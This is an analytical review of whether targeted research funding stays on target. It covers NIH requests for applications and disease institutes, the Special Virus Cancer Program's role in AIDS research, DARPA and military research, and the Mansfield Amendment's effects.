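Research may also drift while the grant is running. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers in 2025 and found that changes of direction between the award and the resulting paper were common. Some changes followed a lucky result or a failed experiment, and others were made by institutions, such as those that moved malaria researchers on to Covid. One interviewee said funders differ in how much they let researchers change course, comparing some to trains and others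 to jeeps. The next section covers how often papers from an RFA stay on its topic.

*Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) used text analysis to classify health research projects that the European Union funded through strategic calls. From one funding period to the next, the project descriptions shifted markedly towards diagnosis, public health and health systems. The papers shifted less, and basic biomedical research remained central to them. Foss's "rhetorical alignment" would produce this pattern. Projects that combine patient studies with laboratory work might also produce it, if the laboratory work leads to more papers. In either case, a funder who judged its influence from the project summaries would overestimate it.

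### What a change of topic costs

Scientists who move to an unfamiliar subject may do worse work there. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, tested a related idea on nearly a million biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2008. Alnor measured each team's *experience*, or how much its members had already published on the paper's topic, and its *specialisation*, or how concentrated their earlier work was on that topic. A professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other subjects has more experience of transplants than a postdoc with five papers, all on transplants, but is less specialised.

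Experience mattered more than specialisation. Alnor compared teams one standard deviation above the average with teams one standard deviation below it. The more experienced teams were more than twice as likely to produce a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. The gain for specialisation was 2.2 points. When the same team published papers on a more familiar and a less familiar topic in the same year, the paper on the more familiar topic had about twice the odds of reaching the top 5%.

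Alnor concludes that moving researchers off their usual topics could make research less influential, and that the best way to promote a subject is to fund the people already working on it. The within-team comparison is strong evidence that teams are cited more for work on topics they have experience with, but it does not show what happens when a funder moves a team to a new topic. A paper outside a team's usual area may be a side project that got less time and money, whereas a targeted grant would pay the team to make the new topic its main work.

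Alnor also reviews other research on changing topics, some of it less discouraging. Hill and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers who switch topics receive fewer citations. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that biomedical researchers did best when they concentrated on a subject for about three years and then changed to another. Yu and colleagues found that the physicists who changed direction most over their careers also gained most in citations. A lasting change of subject may therefore set researchers back less than a temporary one. If so, researchers who leave a subject as soon as the grant ends have done the work of learning it for little benefit.

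Studies that directly compare targeted and open grants have mixed results. In the NIH data, Myers found no statistically significant difference between RFA grants and open grants in how much they raised the standing of the journals that winners published in. Mancuso and Broström describe a French study by Carayol and Lanoë in which open calls led to more heavily cited research than themed ones, although themed grants did more to widen scientists' circles of co-authors. Most RFA applicants had hardly changed topic, so the NIH result is weak evidence of what would happen if the agency paid the fourfold premium to attract scientists whose work was further from the target topic.

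The Sloan Foundation's *Syracuse University*, a summary of a grant for Popp and Acuna's work on energy funding, notes that established researchers who switch subjects may speed up work in the new area while neglecting the subjects they leave. Similarity scores capture only the move into the new area. If a battery scientist gives up promising work on medical implants to answer an energy call, every measure in this section counts the call as a success.

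Researchers early in their careers might be easier to redirect, since they have less experience to give up. The NIH has a grant, named after Stephen Katz, for early-stage researchers who want to change direction. Applicants must explain the change and may not include preliminary data, which removes the advantage of those who have already started. In the Swedish study, however, junior winners, particularly men, tended to move away from the call's topic compared with rejected applicants, although the evidence was statistically weak. Mancuso and Broström wonder whether these winners had already finished the work they proposed and moved on.

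## How often does research funded for one disease serve another?

Congress funds American medical research largely disease by disease. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, each with its own budget, and most of the institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute and the National Eye Institute, are named after a disease or a part of the body. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses this arrangement to measure how often money meant for one disease leads to inventions for another.

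Congress can be specific about the research it wants. In a budget document for 2006, which Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) reprint in an earlier draft of the study, a committee worries that too few scientists are researching pancreatic cancer. But the institutes leave most of the scientific judging to about 180 standing committees of scientists, known as study sections, each covering a scientific subject rather than a disease. A study section on cell signalling may read applications about cancer, diabetes and ageing side by side. Every ordinary grant is therefore linked to a disease through the institute that pays for it and to a scientific subject through the study section that reviewed it.

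Money from the cancer institute is loosely targeted, because a project only has to be potentially relevant to the institute's mission. Requests for applications (RFAs) are more tightly targeted, and the institute usually convenes a special panel to judge the applications. According to Aslan and colleagues, RFAs grew from 2% of NIH grants in 1985 to over 25% in 2015, and their share of the money grew from 5% to 33%.

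The NIH has since turned away from targeted calls. *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026), by a former NIH official, counts 756 new funding announcements of all kinds in 2024, 120 in 2025, and 14 in 2026 by mid-March. *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026) defends the change on the agency's behalf, arguing that narrow calls can keep scientists from proposing unexpected ideas. The NIH now also publishes a list of "Highlighted Topics", and how much money a topic gets depends partly on how many good applications arrive (*Introducing Highlighted Topics*, NIH, 2025). AAU, an association of research universities, reports an NIH official's warning that fewer calls could widen gaps in knowledge about rare and neglected diseases.

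### How a ranking rule produced windfalls

Azoulay and colleagues looked for chance variation in how the NIH turned reviewers' scores into awards, to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the field's promise.

Each committee scored its applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst) and then ranked them all together, whatever disease they concerned. Each institute funded its own applications in order of these ranks until its money ran out. The cutoff was called its *payline*. Whether an application was funded therefore depended on a "rank of ranks", meaning how its rank in its own committee compared with the ranks that the institute's other applications had received in theirs.

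Suppose two committees each receive a cancer application, and the two are equally good. In the first committee, four excellent diabetes applications rank above the cancer application, so it comes fifth. In the second, the competing applications are weaker, and the cancer application comes third. If the cancer institute runs out of money between third and fifth place, it funds only the second application, because the first was ranked against stronger diabetes applications that the cancer institute wouldn't have funded anyway.

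Over a whole research area, such accidents can add up to a windfall. Azoulay and colleagues define an area as one disease, one science and one year, such as cancer and cell signalling in 1995. They took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's payline and assumed that, by luck alone, half of an area's applications in that band would win:

windfall = money the area received near the payline − money it would have received if half of its applications there had won

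In their worked example, two areas of cancer research each have five applications near the funding line, at $2 million apiece. The applications have the same average score and average rank in both areas. Five of these ten applications are funded, so each area can expect $5 million. Tumour physiology wins three grants and gets $6 million, a windfall of $1 million, while cell signalling wins two and gets $4 million, $1 million less than expected.

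The actual analysis also adjusts for scores and ranks. As we would expect if the windfalls were due to luck, an area's windfall in one year does not predict its funding in the year before or after, and it is unrelated to the money the area received for applications far from the funding cutoff. This makes the study much stronger evidence about the effect of money than a comparison of budgets and patents.

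Nobody will be able to repeat it on new grants, because NIH (2025) told all its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026. About half of them had set paylines. Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) say in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* that directors now weigh the reviewers' views alongside factors such as the balance of topics, career stage and geography, and make the final decision themselves.

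### What an extra $10 million led to

The study covers 153,076 grants awarded between 1980 and 2005, and about 232,000 life-science patents that companies obtained up to 2012. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents that cite NIH-funded papers, but for their main result they also included patents that cite similar papers, whoever paid for them. This captures some influence that leaves no direct citation. It also avoids crediting the NIH with new patents when public money merely replaces research that companies would have paid for, because the total number of patents in the area would then stay the same.

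The total rose. An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Azoulay and colleagues then estimated the effect separately for patents in the same disease area as the grant and patents in other areas. The same $10 million led to 1.42 extra patents in the same area and 2.22 in others:

on-target share = 1.42 ÷ (1.42 + 2.22) = 39%

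The draft has smaller numbers, 1.20 and 1.89, but they give the same share.

The 39% is much less certain than it looks. The standard errors are large (0.86 for the same-area figure and 1.08 for the other), so it is unclear which figure is really bigger. The two figures also add up to 3.6 rather than the total of 2.7. When Azoulay and colleagues used all the variation in funding rather than just the windfalls, adjusting for trends in each disease and science, the order reversed, with 2.69 extra patents in the same area and 2.31 in others. That would put the on-target share at 54%, so "about half" is a fair summary of the two estimates.

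Azoulay and colleagues assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the most of the papers cited in that patent, without reading the patent to see what it was meant to treat. A diabetes drug whose inventors relied mostly on papers funded by the cancer institute would therefore count as a cancer patent, and the institute's research would appear to have served its own disease when it had served another.

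The rule can also make an institute look less accurate than it was. Three of the institutes in the study are not devoted to a particular disease. One funds general laboratory biology, one genome research and one imaging technology. If a cancer drug draws mainly on general biology, the study assigns it to the general institute, and any cancer grant that contributed looks off target. Azoulay and colleagues found that their main result, on the total number of patents, holds without these three institutes. It is hard to say whether the two kinds of error cancel out in the on-target share.

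Part of the spillover comes from the kind of work the NIH pays for. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, the cancer institute funds a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, which may also help people who study ageing or tissue regrowth. Earlier economists mostly looked for the effects of a disease's funding only on that disease, so if half of the effects fall elsewhere, they missed half of the return.

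### Comparing 39% with a baseline

An on-target share of 39% may sound low, but the baseline share is probably much lower. The institutes' budgets allow a rough estimate of it. Between 1980 and 2005, going by the average budgets that Azoulay and colleagues list in their draft, the cancer institute had about 20% of the combined budget of the 18 institutes they studied, and the smallest institute had under 2%. Suppose that the uses of research were spread across diseases in proportion to these budgets, regardless of which institute had paid. Cancer money would then lead to a cancer patent 20% of the time, and the smallest institute's money would hit its own area less than 2% of the time. Averaged over every dollar that the 18 institutes spent, the baseline comes to about 9%:

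lift = 39% ÷ 9% ≈ 4

A patent that resulted from an institute's funding was about four times as likely to be in that institute's area as it would have been if uses had been distributed in proportion to budgets. Using the 54% figure, it would be nearly six times as likely.

This baseline is crude, and its errors probably make the lift look too high. Patents are not distributed in proportion to budgets. About 15 years after funding, more than 60% of grants from the infectious-disease institute had produced work that a patent cited, compared with 20% of grants from the mental-health institute. If patents cluster in a few diseases, more of them would fall in those areas by chance. If the baseline were 20%, the lift would be about 2. The study's labeling of patents adds to the problem, because citing an institute's papers makes a patent more likely to carry that institute's label.

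Aiming research also differs from choosing it. A biologist who studies tumours out of curiosity will produce results useful against cancer whether the cancer institute or the general one pays. Scientists rarely change topic much for a grant, so much of the lift may come from institutes picking people who were already working on their disease. The windfalls can't separate the two effects, because they changed an area's funding but not its goal.

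Every patent also counts equally toward the 39%, although very few lead to a medicine. The same $10 million produced only about 0.08 extra patents on drugs in late trials or on the market. Azoulay and colleagues do not divide these by disease, so they give no on-target share for funders who care about treatments rather than patents.

### From grants to papers

Patents show how companies used the research. Aslan and colleagues studied an earlier stage, checking whether the papers from a grant were about what the grant was for.

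They could do this because Congress had asked the NIH to account for its spending by subject. Since 2008 the agency has sorted its grants into categories, now nearly 300, such as "breast cancer", "malaria" and "genetics". A typical grant has about six. The NIH doesn't sort the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program on the summaries of already categorized grants, then used it to categorize the papers. The study covers about 91,000 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, worth $94 billion, and 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a resulting paper. It calls a category "unexpected" if the paper has it and the grant does not.

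In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some of these differences are trivial, such as a switch between the NIH's categories for "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". Aslan and colleagues therefore merged categories that tend to occur together into 32 groups and counted again.

The program also makes mistakes. To allow for them, Aslan and colleagues worked out how often it wrongly assigned each category, deleted unexpected categories at random at that rate, and repeated this 100 times. The results were:

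| Measure | All categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, corrected for the program's errors | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| The same, corrected for the program's errors | 35% | 30% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

The correction removes categories that the program wrongly marked as unexpected, but it doesn't add the unexpected ones that the program missed. In a small check, two experts classified 38 pairs by hand, using a standard list of diseases. They confirmed 18 of the 19 pairs that the program had marked as unexpected, but also found an unexpected disease in 4 of the 19 that it had marked as on target.

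Aslan and colleagues point out that these results offer some support to both sides of the old argument. Most papers cover a subject that the grant did not mention, as Bush would have predicted. But only 13% cover none of the grant's subjects, which Kilgore could have cited in his defence.

The 70% is the weaker of these two numbers as evidence of spillovers between diseases, because a paper needs only one new category to count, and many of the categories are not diseases. If a diabetes grant leads to a diabetes paper that the program also labels "genetics", the pair counts toward the 70%, though no other disease has benefited. The 13% can miss spillovers, because it excludes any paper that shares a single category with its grant, even one as broad as "clinical research". Some papers would share a category with their grants even if they had been matched at random. Aslan and colleagues do not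 report how many, so their study gives no figure for lift.

Many papers also acknowledge more than one grant, and the 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different papers. If a cancer grant and an ageing grant both supported a paper on tumours in old mice, ageing may be an unexpected topic for the cancer grant even though the other grant was awarded to study it.

### Why would RFA grants stray more?

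Papers from RFA grants had slightly more unexpected categories than papers from other grants, the opposite of what we would expect if tighter targeting kept research on its subject. Aslan and colleagues compared grants from the same institutes and starting years, and adjusted for size, number of categories and whether the grant was the NIH's standard type for individual projects. RFA papers were 4.4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, and their average share of unexpected categories was 3.5 points higher.

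By contrast, the share of unexpected categories was 3.3 points lower for grants for research on a disease than for other grants, although these grants were no less likely to lead to a paper with at least one such category. This only weakly supports the idea that basic research has wider uses, because among standard project grants alone the difference shrinks to 0.7 points and is no longer statistically significant. The RFA result remains significant among those grants, at 2.5 points.

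Aslan and colleagues stress that their study is descriptive and does not identify causes. Scientists who answer RFAs may differ from other scientists, and their projects may differ too. RFAs also fund many large collaborations, in which dozens of people may acknowledge the same grant for loosely related work. When Aslan and colleagues adjusted for grant type in more detail, the 4.4-point gap fell to 2.8 points.

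Foss's "rhetorical alignment" could account for some of the rest. An immunologist might describe a project to fit a call for Zika research, win the grant, and then publish the immunology that the lab was doing anyway. The grant would be classed as Zika research because of its summary, but the resulting papers would not. RFAs also often cover neglected areas, where it may be harder to predict what a project will find. Aslan and colleagues suggest separating the RFAs that Congress or patient groups requested from those that staff designed, which would help test this.

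None of this shows how often RFA papers stay on the RFA's topic, because Aslan and colleagues compared each paper with its own grant, which may already have drifted from the RFA. Their findings still count against the belief that an RFA reliably keeps scientists on a narrow path, and against paying extra for one in the expectation of fewer surprises.

### Basic grants, applied grants and the amount of use

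Part of Bush's worry was that targeted research would be less useful overall, regardless of how often it hit its target. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) offers a way to check this. It grouped 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 by several measures of how applied they were, and counted how many had led to a paper that a company's patent later cited.

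Grants whose summaries mentioned a disease were only slightly more likely than others to produce work that a patent cited (35% compared with 30%). The rates were also similar for research on patients and other research, and for RFA grants and ordinary ones, though RFAs were slightly ahead when Li and colleagues counted only patents on approved drugs. Even among grants unrelated to a disease, work on simple organisms was cited in patents almost as often as work on animals closer to humans.

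Research not aimed at a disease took longer to reach a drug patent, but its patent count kept rising after the count for disease-oriented grants had begun to level off. A study covering a short period would therefore favor applied research, as Project Hindsight did.

Unlike Comroe and Dripps, Li and colleagues included the grants that led nowhere. They found that targeted medical grants seem about as useful as untargeted ones, which doesn't fit either side's argument well. But the study counts a grant as a success if even one patent cites its work, so a grant that led to fifty inventions scores the same as one that led to a minor variation on an existing pill. The study also doesn't record which disease each patent was for.

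### The hunt for cancer viruses

Averages like these don't show how individual spillovers happen. One of the most famous came from a programme managed far more tightly than an ordinary NIH grant.

In 1964, with $10 million from Congress, the National Cancer Institute began searching for viruses that cause leukaemia in people. Scientists already knew that viruses could cause cancer in chickens and mice, and they hoped finding a human one would lead to a vaccine. The institute later widened the search to other cancers and renamed it the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its managers planned the research on flow charts, in the style of a weapons project, and bought much of it through contracts, which let them specify the work. In 1974 a review committee under the biologist Norton Zinder complained that too few outsiders could take part.

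The programme did badly on its own terms. Several of the human cancer viruses that researchers announced turned out to be animal viruses that had contaminated their cultures, and no vaccine had appeared when the institute wound the programme down around the end of the 1970s. In the early 1980s Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany did link cervical cancer to papillomaviruses, and a vaccine against them reached the market in 2006. But the American programme had put most of its effort into a different family, now called retroviruses.

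The programme mattered for AIDS because of that choice. Its contractors grew animal retroviruses in bulk and supplied them to other laboratories. In 1970 David Baltimore, who had mostly studied polio and similar viruses, used mouse leukaemia virus from the programme to discover reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani found it independently in a chicken virus. The discovery explained how retroviruses insert themselves into a cell's genes. The programme later supplied the enzyme too, and geneticists used it to copy genes that had nothing to do with viruses or cancer.

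Meanwhile Robert Gallo's laboratory at the cancer institute, which had taken part in the hunt, found a way to keep alive in culture human T cells, the white blood cells that HIV attacks. In 1980 the laboratory reported the first human retrovirus, the cause of a rare leukaemia. Doctors described the first AIDS patients a year later. In 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues in Paris found HIV by growing a patient's cells and testing them for reverse transcriptase. Gallo's group then helped to show that the virus caused AIDS and grew enough of it for a blood test, which American regulators approved in 1985. The first drug against HIV, AZT, blocks reverse transcriptase. A cancer researcher, Jerome Horwitz, had made it in 1964 as a treatment for leukaemia, but it had failed.

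Finding the cause of AIDS would almost certainly have taken longer without two decades of work on retroviruses. It is less clear how much credit the programme deserves, because Temin had been pursuing his idea about these viruses for years and didn't need the programme's mice. Ordinary grants also supported much of the research.

The programme had a narrow goal, but researchers still used its tools for other work. Much of what they used was general equipment: viruses, an enzyme and a way of growing cells. But nobody in 1964 could have justified the money by pointing to AIDS, and the virus that caused AIDS happened to belong to the family the programme had studied. If it had come from another family, most of the programme's expertise would have been of little use against it.

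## Did DARPA and other military research mainly serve military uses?

Unplanned uses can take military research further from its goal than medical research. If a health agency funds cancer research that leads to an HIV test, it has still improved health, but online shopping does much less for defence, even though it relies on a computer network that a defence department funded. However, defence departments have more control over how findings are used, because the armed forces can buy the resulting products themselves. We might therefore expect military research to stay closer to its goal than medical research does.

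### How DARPA works

The US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and added "Defense" to the name in 1972. The agency has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and other organisations to do the research.

DARPA's programme managers make most of the choices. According to *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), they often come from companies or universities and stay for only three to five years. They can award close to half a million dollars with little or no oversight. Because they leave so soon, they look for people who can produce results quickly.

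At the NIH, scientists propose most of the questions and a committee ranks them. At DARPA, one manager can have a large say in both the question and who works on it. This lets DARPA aim research more precisely than the NIH usually can, but it also makes the aim depend heavily on who the manager is.

This much freedom could lead to favouritism. Ebrahimi and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, then compared them with the managers' careers. Organisations where the manager had once worked or studied received about $16 million to $20 million each on average, compared with $3 million to $5 million for others. The organisations with these ties also later produced more patents, even after adjusting for their earlier patents and DARPA funding. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former colleagues'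 abilities that outsiders don't.

They also found that these organisations won more military contracts afterwards. This is the closest the study comes to measuring military use, since a later contract in the same industry suggests that the military wanted something the grantee could make. But the contract may be unrelated to the DARPA project, and a company that is good at winning DARPA funding is probably also good at winning other military contracts.

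The Army, Navy and Air Force, rather than DARPA, decide whether to adopt the technology DARPA has funded, and they sometimes become its first large customer when few civilians want it yet. In 1959, for example, ARPA gave a small company about $1 million to build a laser, over three times what the company had asked for, with military uses such as range-finding in mind. A rival company built the first laser in 1960, but civilian demand took years to develop, and in 1969 the Defense Department still made up about 63% of the laser market. When growth in military orders slowed in the early 1970s, laser companies turned their research towards civilian products.

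### A missile and a network

In the late 1970s, American military planners worried about how many tanks the Soviet Union had in Europe. Under a programme called Tank Breaker, DARPA set out to develop a missile that a soldier could carry and that would steer itself to a tank after launch, so the soldier could take cover. The missile needed a heat-sensing camera and electronics small enough to fit in its nose. The Army took over the work, and the resulting missile, the Javelin, entered service in 1996 as the kind of weapon DARPA had wanted.

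Whitehair and Johnson (2026), in *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, link precision-guided weapons to early DARPA research on lasers, microelectronics and electro-optics (devices that convert between light and electrical signals). Their examples are the Javelin, the JDAM (a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one) and an air-to-air missile. They rely on DARPA's own account of its breakthroughs, which is unlikely to give much space to failures. The links also differ between weapons. The JDAM steers by satellite signals and motion sensors, so it probably draws more on microelectronics research than on laser research.

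ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, is the usual example of military research that came to be used for other purposes. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, had three terminals, each connected to a different distant computer with its own commands. He wanted one network for all of them. ARPA was also paying for expensive computers at universities around the country, and a network would let researchers share them. The first two computers exchanged a message in October 1969.

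Charles Herzfeld, the ARPA director who approved the first money for the network, said that its aim was to give researchers access to scarce computers, and denied the common belief that it was built to survive a nuclear war. The belief has some basis, because Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had earlier designed a network for the Air Force that was meant to survive an attack and that broke messages into blocks in a similar way. Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's deputy director during the network's construction, later gave military command and control, including control of nuclear forces, as a reason for funding it. Taylor and Lukasik may both have described their own motives accurately, since an engineer can want to connect computers while the agency's leaders fund the work because the military will need connected computers too.

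Within a few years most of the network's traffic was email, so if the goal was to share computers, the use soon changed. If the goal was military communication, the network partly met it. In 1983 the Defense Department split off a separate network for military traffic. Universities, and later companies, built civilian networks using the same technical rules, which ARPA had also paid for. The technology was very valuable to the armed forces, but their uses were a tiny fraction of the total.

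### Who builds on defence-funded papers?

People know these two stories because of how they ended, so they can't show how often either outcome happens. For a broader sample, Whitehair and Johnson collected papers published between 2010 and 2015 that acknowledged money from DARPA or from the research offices of the Army, Navy or Air Force. They then looked for patents that cited those papers and checked which belonged to companies that had held a prime contract, meaning one made directly with the Pentagon, during those years.

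| Funder | Citing patents | Held by contractors | Contractors' share of patents | Contractors' share of patent owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 6,847 | 1,851 | 27.0% | 14.8% |
| Army | 3,376 | 929 | 27.5% | 17.0% |
| Navy | 4,731 | 1,217 | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Air Force | 4,463 | 1,130 | 25.0% | 18.7% |

(The Air Force's counts actually give 25.3%, which makes the range even narrower.)

About a quarter of the patents belong to contractors, whichever agency funded the research. Whitehair and Johnson take this to mean that the four agencies fund research of similar relevance to defence, and that a stable share of it is useful to the defence industry. The similarity is surprising because the Army and Air Force offices in the study fund only basic research, while DARPA and the Navy also fund applied research and technology development. If applied work led to a larger share of military uses,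 DARPA's figure should be well above the Air Force's, but it is only about two percentage points higher.

Another possible explanation for the similar shares is that the four agencies fund many of the same fields, and the same companies patent heavily in those fields. If contractors own about a quarter of all patents in electronics and computing, they will own about a quarter of the patents citing almost any set of papers on those subjects. The shares would also be closer together if a paper that acknowledged two of the agencies counted for both.

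A comparison with civilian funding would help settle this, but Whitehair and Johnson did not make one. If contractors held 13% of the patents that cite similar papers funded by the National Science Foundation, military funding would have a lift of about 2. If they held 26%, the lift would be 1, and the military's goal would have made no difference to who used the research. The databases Whitehair and Johnson used also cover civilian funders, so someone could make this comparison with fairly little effort.

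Even with a baseline, the share would measure who owns the patents, not what the inventions do. A company that sold office computers to the Pentagon counts as a contractor, so its patent on a games console would count as a defence use. For DARPA-funded papers, the table's figures work out to an average of about 14 citing patents per contractor and about seven per other owner. This suggests that many of the contractors are large companies, which often have plenty of civilian business. IBM, Intel and Google were prominent among the companies whose patents cited the research.

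Other errors lower the share. A subcontractor that makes missile parts does not count if it had no direct contract with the Pentagon. Companies may keep weapons work secret, and Whitehair and Johnson note that security controls probably keep much of DARPA's and the Navy's applied work out of the journals. The study therefore covers the part of military research that was most open to civilians. It's good evidence that many civilian companies build on that part, but I would not read the 26% as an estimate of how much military research ends up in military use.

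The 26% is also consistent with Project Hindsight's 95%, which came from tracing weapons back to their sources. Military research can supply most of what goes into a missile even if most uses of that research have nothing to do with missiles.

### When Congress demanded military relevance

In 1969 Congress tried to make the Pentagon aim its research more narrowly. Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, thought civilian agencies should pay for research without a clear military purpose. For the 1970 budget year, the Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The next year Congress softened the rule and required only a "potential" relationship, as judged by the Secretary of Defense.

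Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out what the Pentagon had done about it. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that officials reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or 6.5%. Of these, 220 had a total of $8.8 million from the 1970 budget, about 2% of that year's funds for basic research.

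Nobody had defined the phrase "direct and apparent". In the Navy's general physics programme, the first reviewers disqualified five of 200 projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47. An Army office disqualified 28 projects with current funding, and headquarters reinstated half. Military officials told the auditors that almost any project could count as relevant if somebody described it in the right words.

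ARPA disqualified none of its roughly 400 projects. Its director told Congress that the agency had already reviewed all its research in 1967 and 1968 and pushed it towards defence. GAO's auditors thought that ARPA had also read the law more loosely than the armed services had. One ARPA project, expected to cost $9.6 million, was to build computer tools for behavioural scientists. In a four-page justification, ARPA suggested that the tools might help the military keep track of spare parts, plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes, or work out why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down so many aircraft. GAO thought the project might suit the National Science Foundation better. It also doubted some of the projects on a list of ARPA's other behavioural research, which included a study of how people used the new ARPA computer network.

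Foss's phrase "rhetorical alignment" fits much of this, but some of the disqualifications were real. Some projects were disqualified because they were a long way from any use. The Army had spent about $289,000 over 16 years on the mathematics of Riemann surfaces, even though five of its own laboratories said they had no direct application for it. Others were disqualified because they would have been useful to civilians too. The Air Force dropped research on detecting viruses quickly because it would use the techniques just as a civilian hospital would, and work on a better rabies vaccine because rabies was not a uniquely military problem.

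Soldiers catch diseases, so these projects might well have served the armed forces. Dropping them would raise the military share of the remaining uses, because the research with the most civilian uses would be gone, but it could also reduce the number of military uses. Rejecting research because it has other uses is therefore a poor way to get more of the use a funder wants.

The amendment probably had little effect at universities that already did a lot of military work. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) examined all 111 military contracts active at Stanford University on one day in February 1971. Glantz and Albers concluded that the amendment had not significantly changed the work, because most of the contracts dated from before the amendment and already met its test. The Pentagon received between four and ten times as many proposals as it could fund,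 so it could pick professors whose interests suited it and didn't need to tell them what to study.

The professors often saw their work differently than their military sponsors did. The Army described a study of disordered semiconductors as relevant to night-vision devices. The physicist in charge objected that there was no connection, and later said the work was no more likely to help with night vision than similar research paid for by a civilian agency. The Navy supported a particle accelerator at Stanford, although most of the physics had no apparent military application. It wanted to learn from the accelerator's giant refrigerator because very cold electronics might improve radar.

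Glantz and Albers criticized the university's dependence on military money and believed that the Pentagon bought research only to meet military needs. They may have trusted its officials' statements too much. They wrote that a proposal needed approval from both scientific referees and a military laboratory, but the GAO's auditors found mathematics projects that the Army had renewed for years without any laboratory calling them important. Their Stanford study has better support for its claim that a funder and a scientist can honestly give different purposes for the same experiment. Which purpose the research ends up serving depends on who later uses the result, and Glantz and Albers did not trace that.

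*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in the Pentagon's calls for research on AI. Calls for basic research can draw academics into a military agenda while making it easier for them to avoid thinking of their work as serving lethal ends. What researchers promise to deliver also shapes what the military asks for. If so, comparing a project's results with the goal in the call will overstate the funder's influence, because researchers helped to write the goal.

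### Less money or a narrower remit?

Funding fell while officials argued over relevance. The postwar boom in physics funding ended suddenly at the end of the 1960s, according to Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026). *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the long-run effects on universities. The Defense Department had been the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, its funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

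The cuts hit some people and subjects harder than others, so Gross, Sampat and Zhang compare early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 with their peers, and follow the technologies most exposed to the cuts. The funded scientists became more likely to leave universities, and many went into industry, where some became more likely to patent. Across the country, universities employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Science-based innovation appears to have declined in the related technologies, and the United States lost some of its lead in fields the military had driven.

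The military also lost out, but only after a delay. In the most exposed areas of technology, defence patents that drew on science increased at first, then declined over the long run. Fewer people with PhDs joined the defence industry.

Scientists leaving universities could produce this pattern. Physicists who lost their grants took their knowledge to companies, which would bring a burst of patents. The universities then trained fewer successors, so the supply of people and ideas shrank. On this account, the cuts did damage because they took money away, and the result would have been much the same if Congress had never mentioned relevance.

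A narrower remit could also produce it. If the Pentagon kept the projects closest to a weapon and dropped the rest, defence patents might rise for a few years as engineers used up existing knowledge, then fall because nobody had replaced it. This would be much more worrying for anyone who wants to aim research tightly, because the tight aim itself would have led to fewer defence patents in the end.

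Judging by the audit, money is a more likely cause of most of the decline than the amendment. The amendment disqualified projects with only 2% of the year's basic research funds, compared with a fall of nearly two-thirds, and officials had already spent or committed three-quarters of that 2%. The 2% does understate the amendment's effect, because many projects received money year after year. For example, the 72 disqualified Air Force projects with 1970 funding had received $3.9 million that year and nearly $19 million in earlier years. The law may also have discouraged scientists from applying and made officials more cautious about new proposals. GAO reports in a separate audit that the Air Force began to require a written assessment of whether each project would suit another agency better. Even so, the amendment is unlikely to explain most of the decline, because most projects met its requirements.

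Old records may allow a cleaner test of the remit's effect. The National Science Foundation asked for a larger budget for 1971, partly to rescue good projects that the Pentagon had dropped. A researcher could compare the rescued projects with similar ones that the military had kept, preferably using borderline cases on which reviewers disagreed. Both groups would have had money, but only the kept projects would still have had a military sponsor. If those projects led to more military uses, the sponsor's goal would be a plausible reason.

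The results are still evidence that military research was useful to the military. Gross and colleagues found that cutting university work harmed defence patenting, whereas it would have done little harm if that work had served only civilians. The harm took years to appear and came partly through people. A count of which companies cite which papers, like Whitehair and Johnson's, would miss an engineer who learned physics on a Navy grant and then spent 30 years designing radar.

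### What happens when defence research grows

In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) study what companies do when governments spend more. They use data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual companies in France.

Moretti and colleagues use changes in predicted defence research spending to isolate shifts in funding that did not depend on an industry's prospects. This helps them avoid crediting public money with growth that would have happened anyway. Military budgets often respond to wars and threats, and a government that fears its neighbour will spend more on aircraft research whether or not its aircraft makers have promising ideas.

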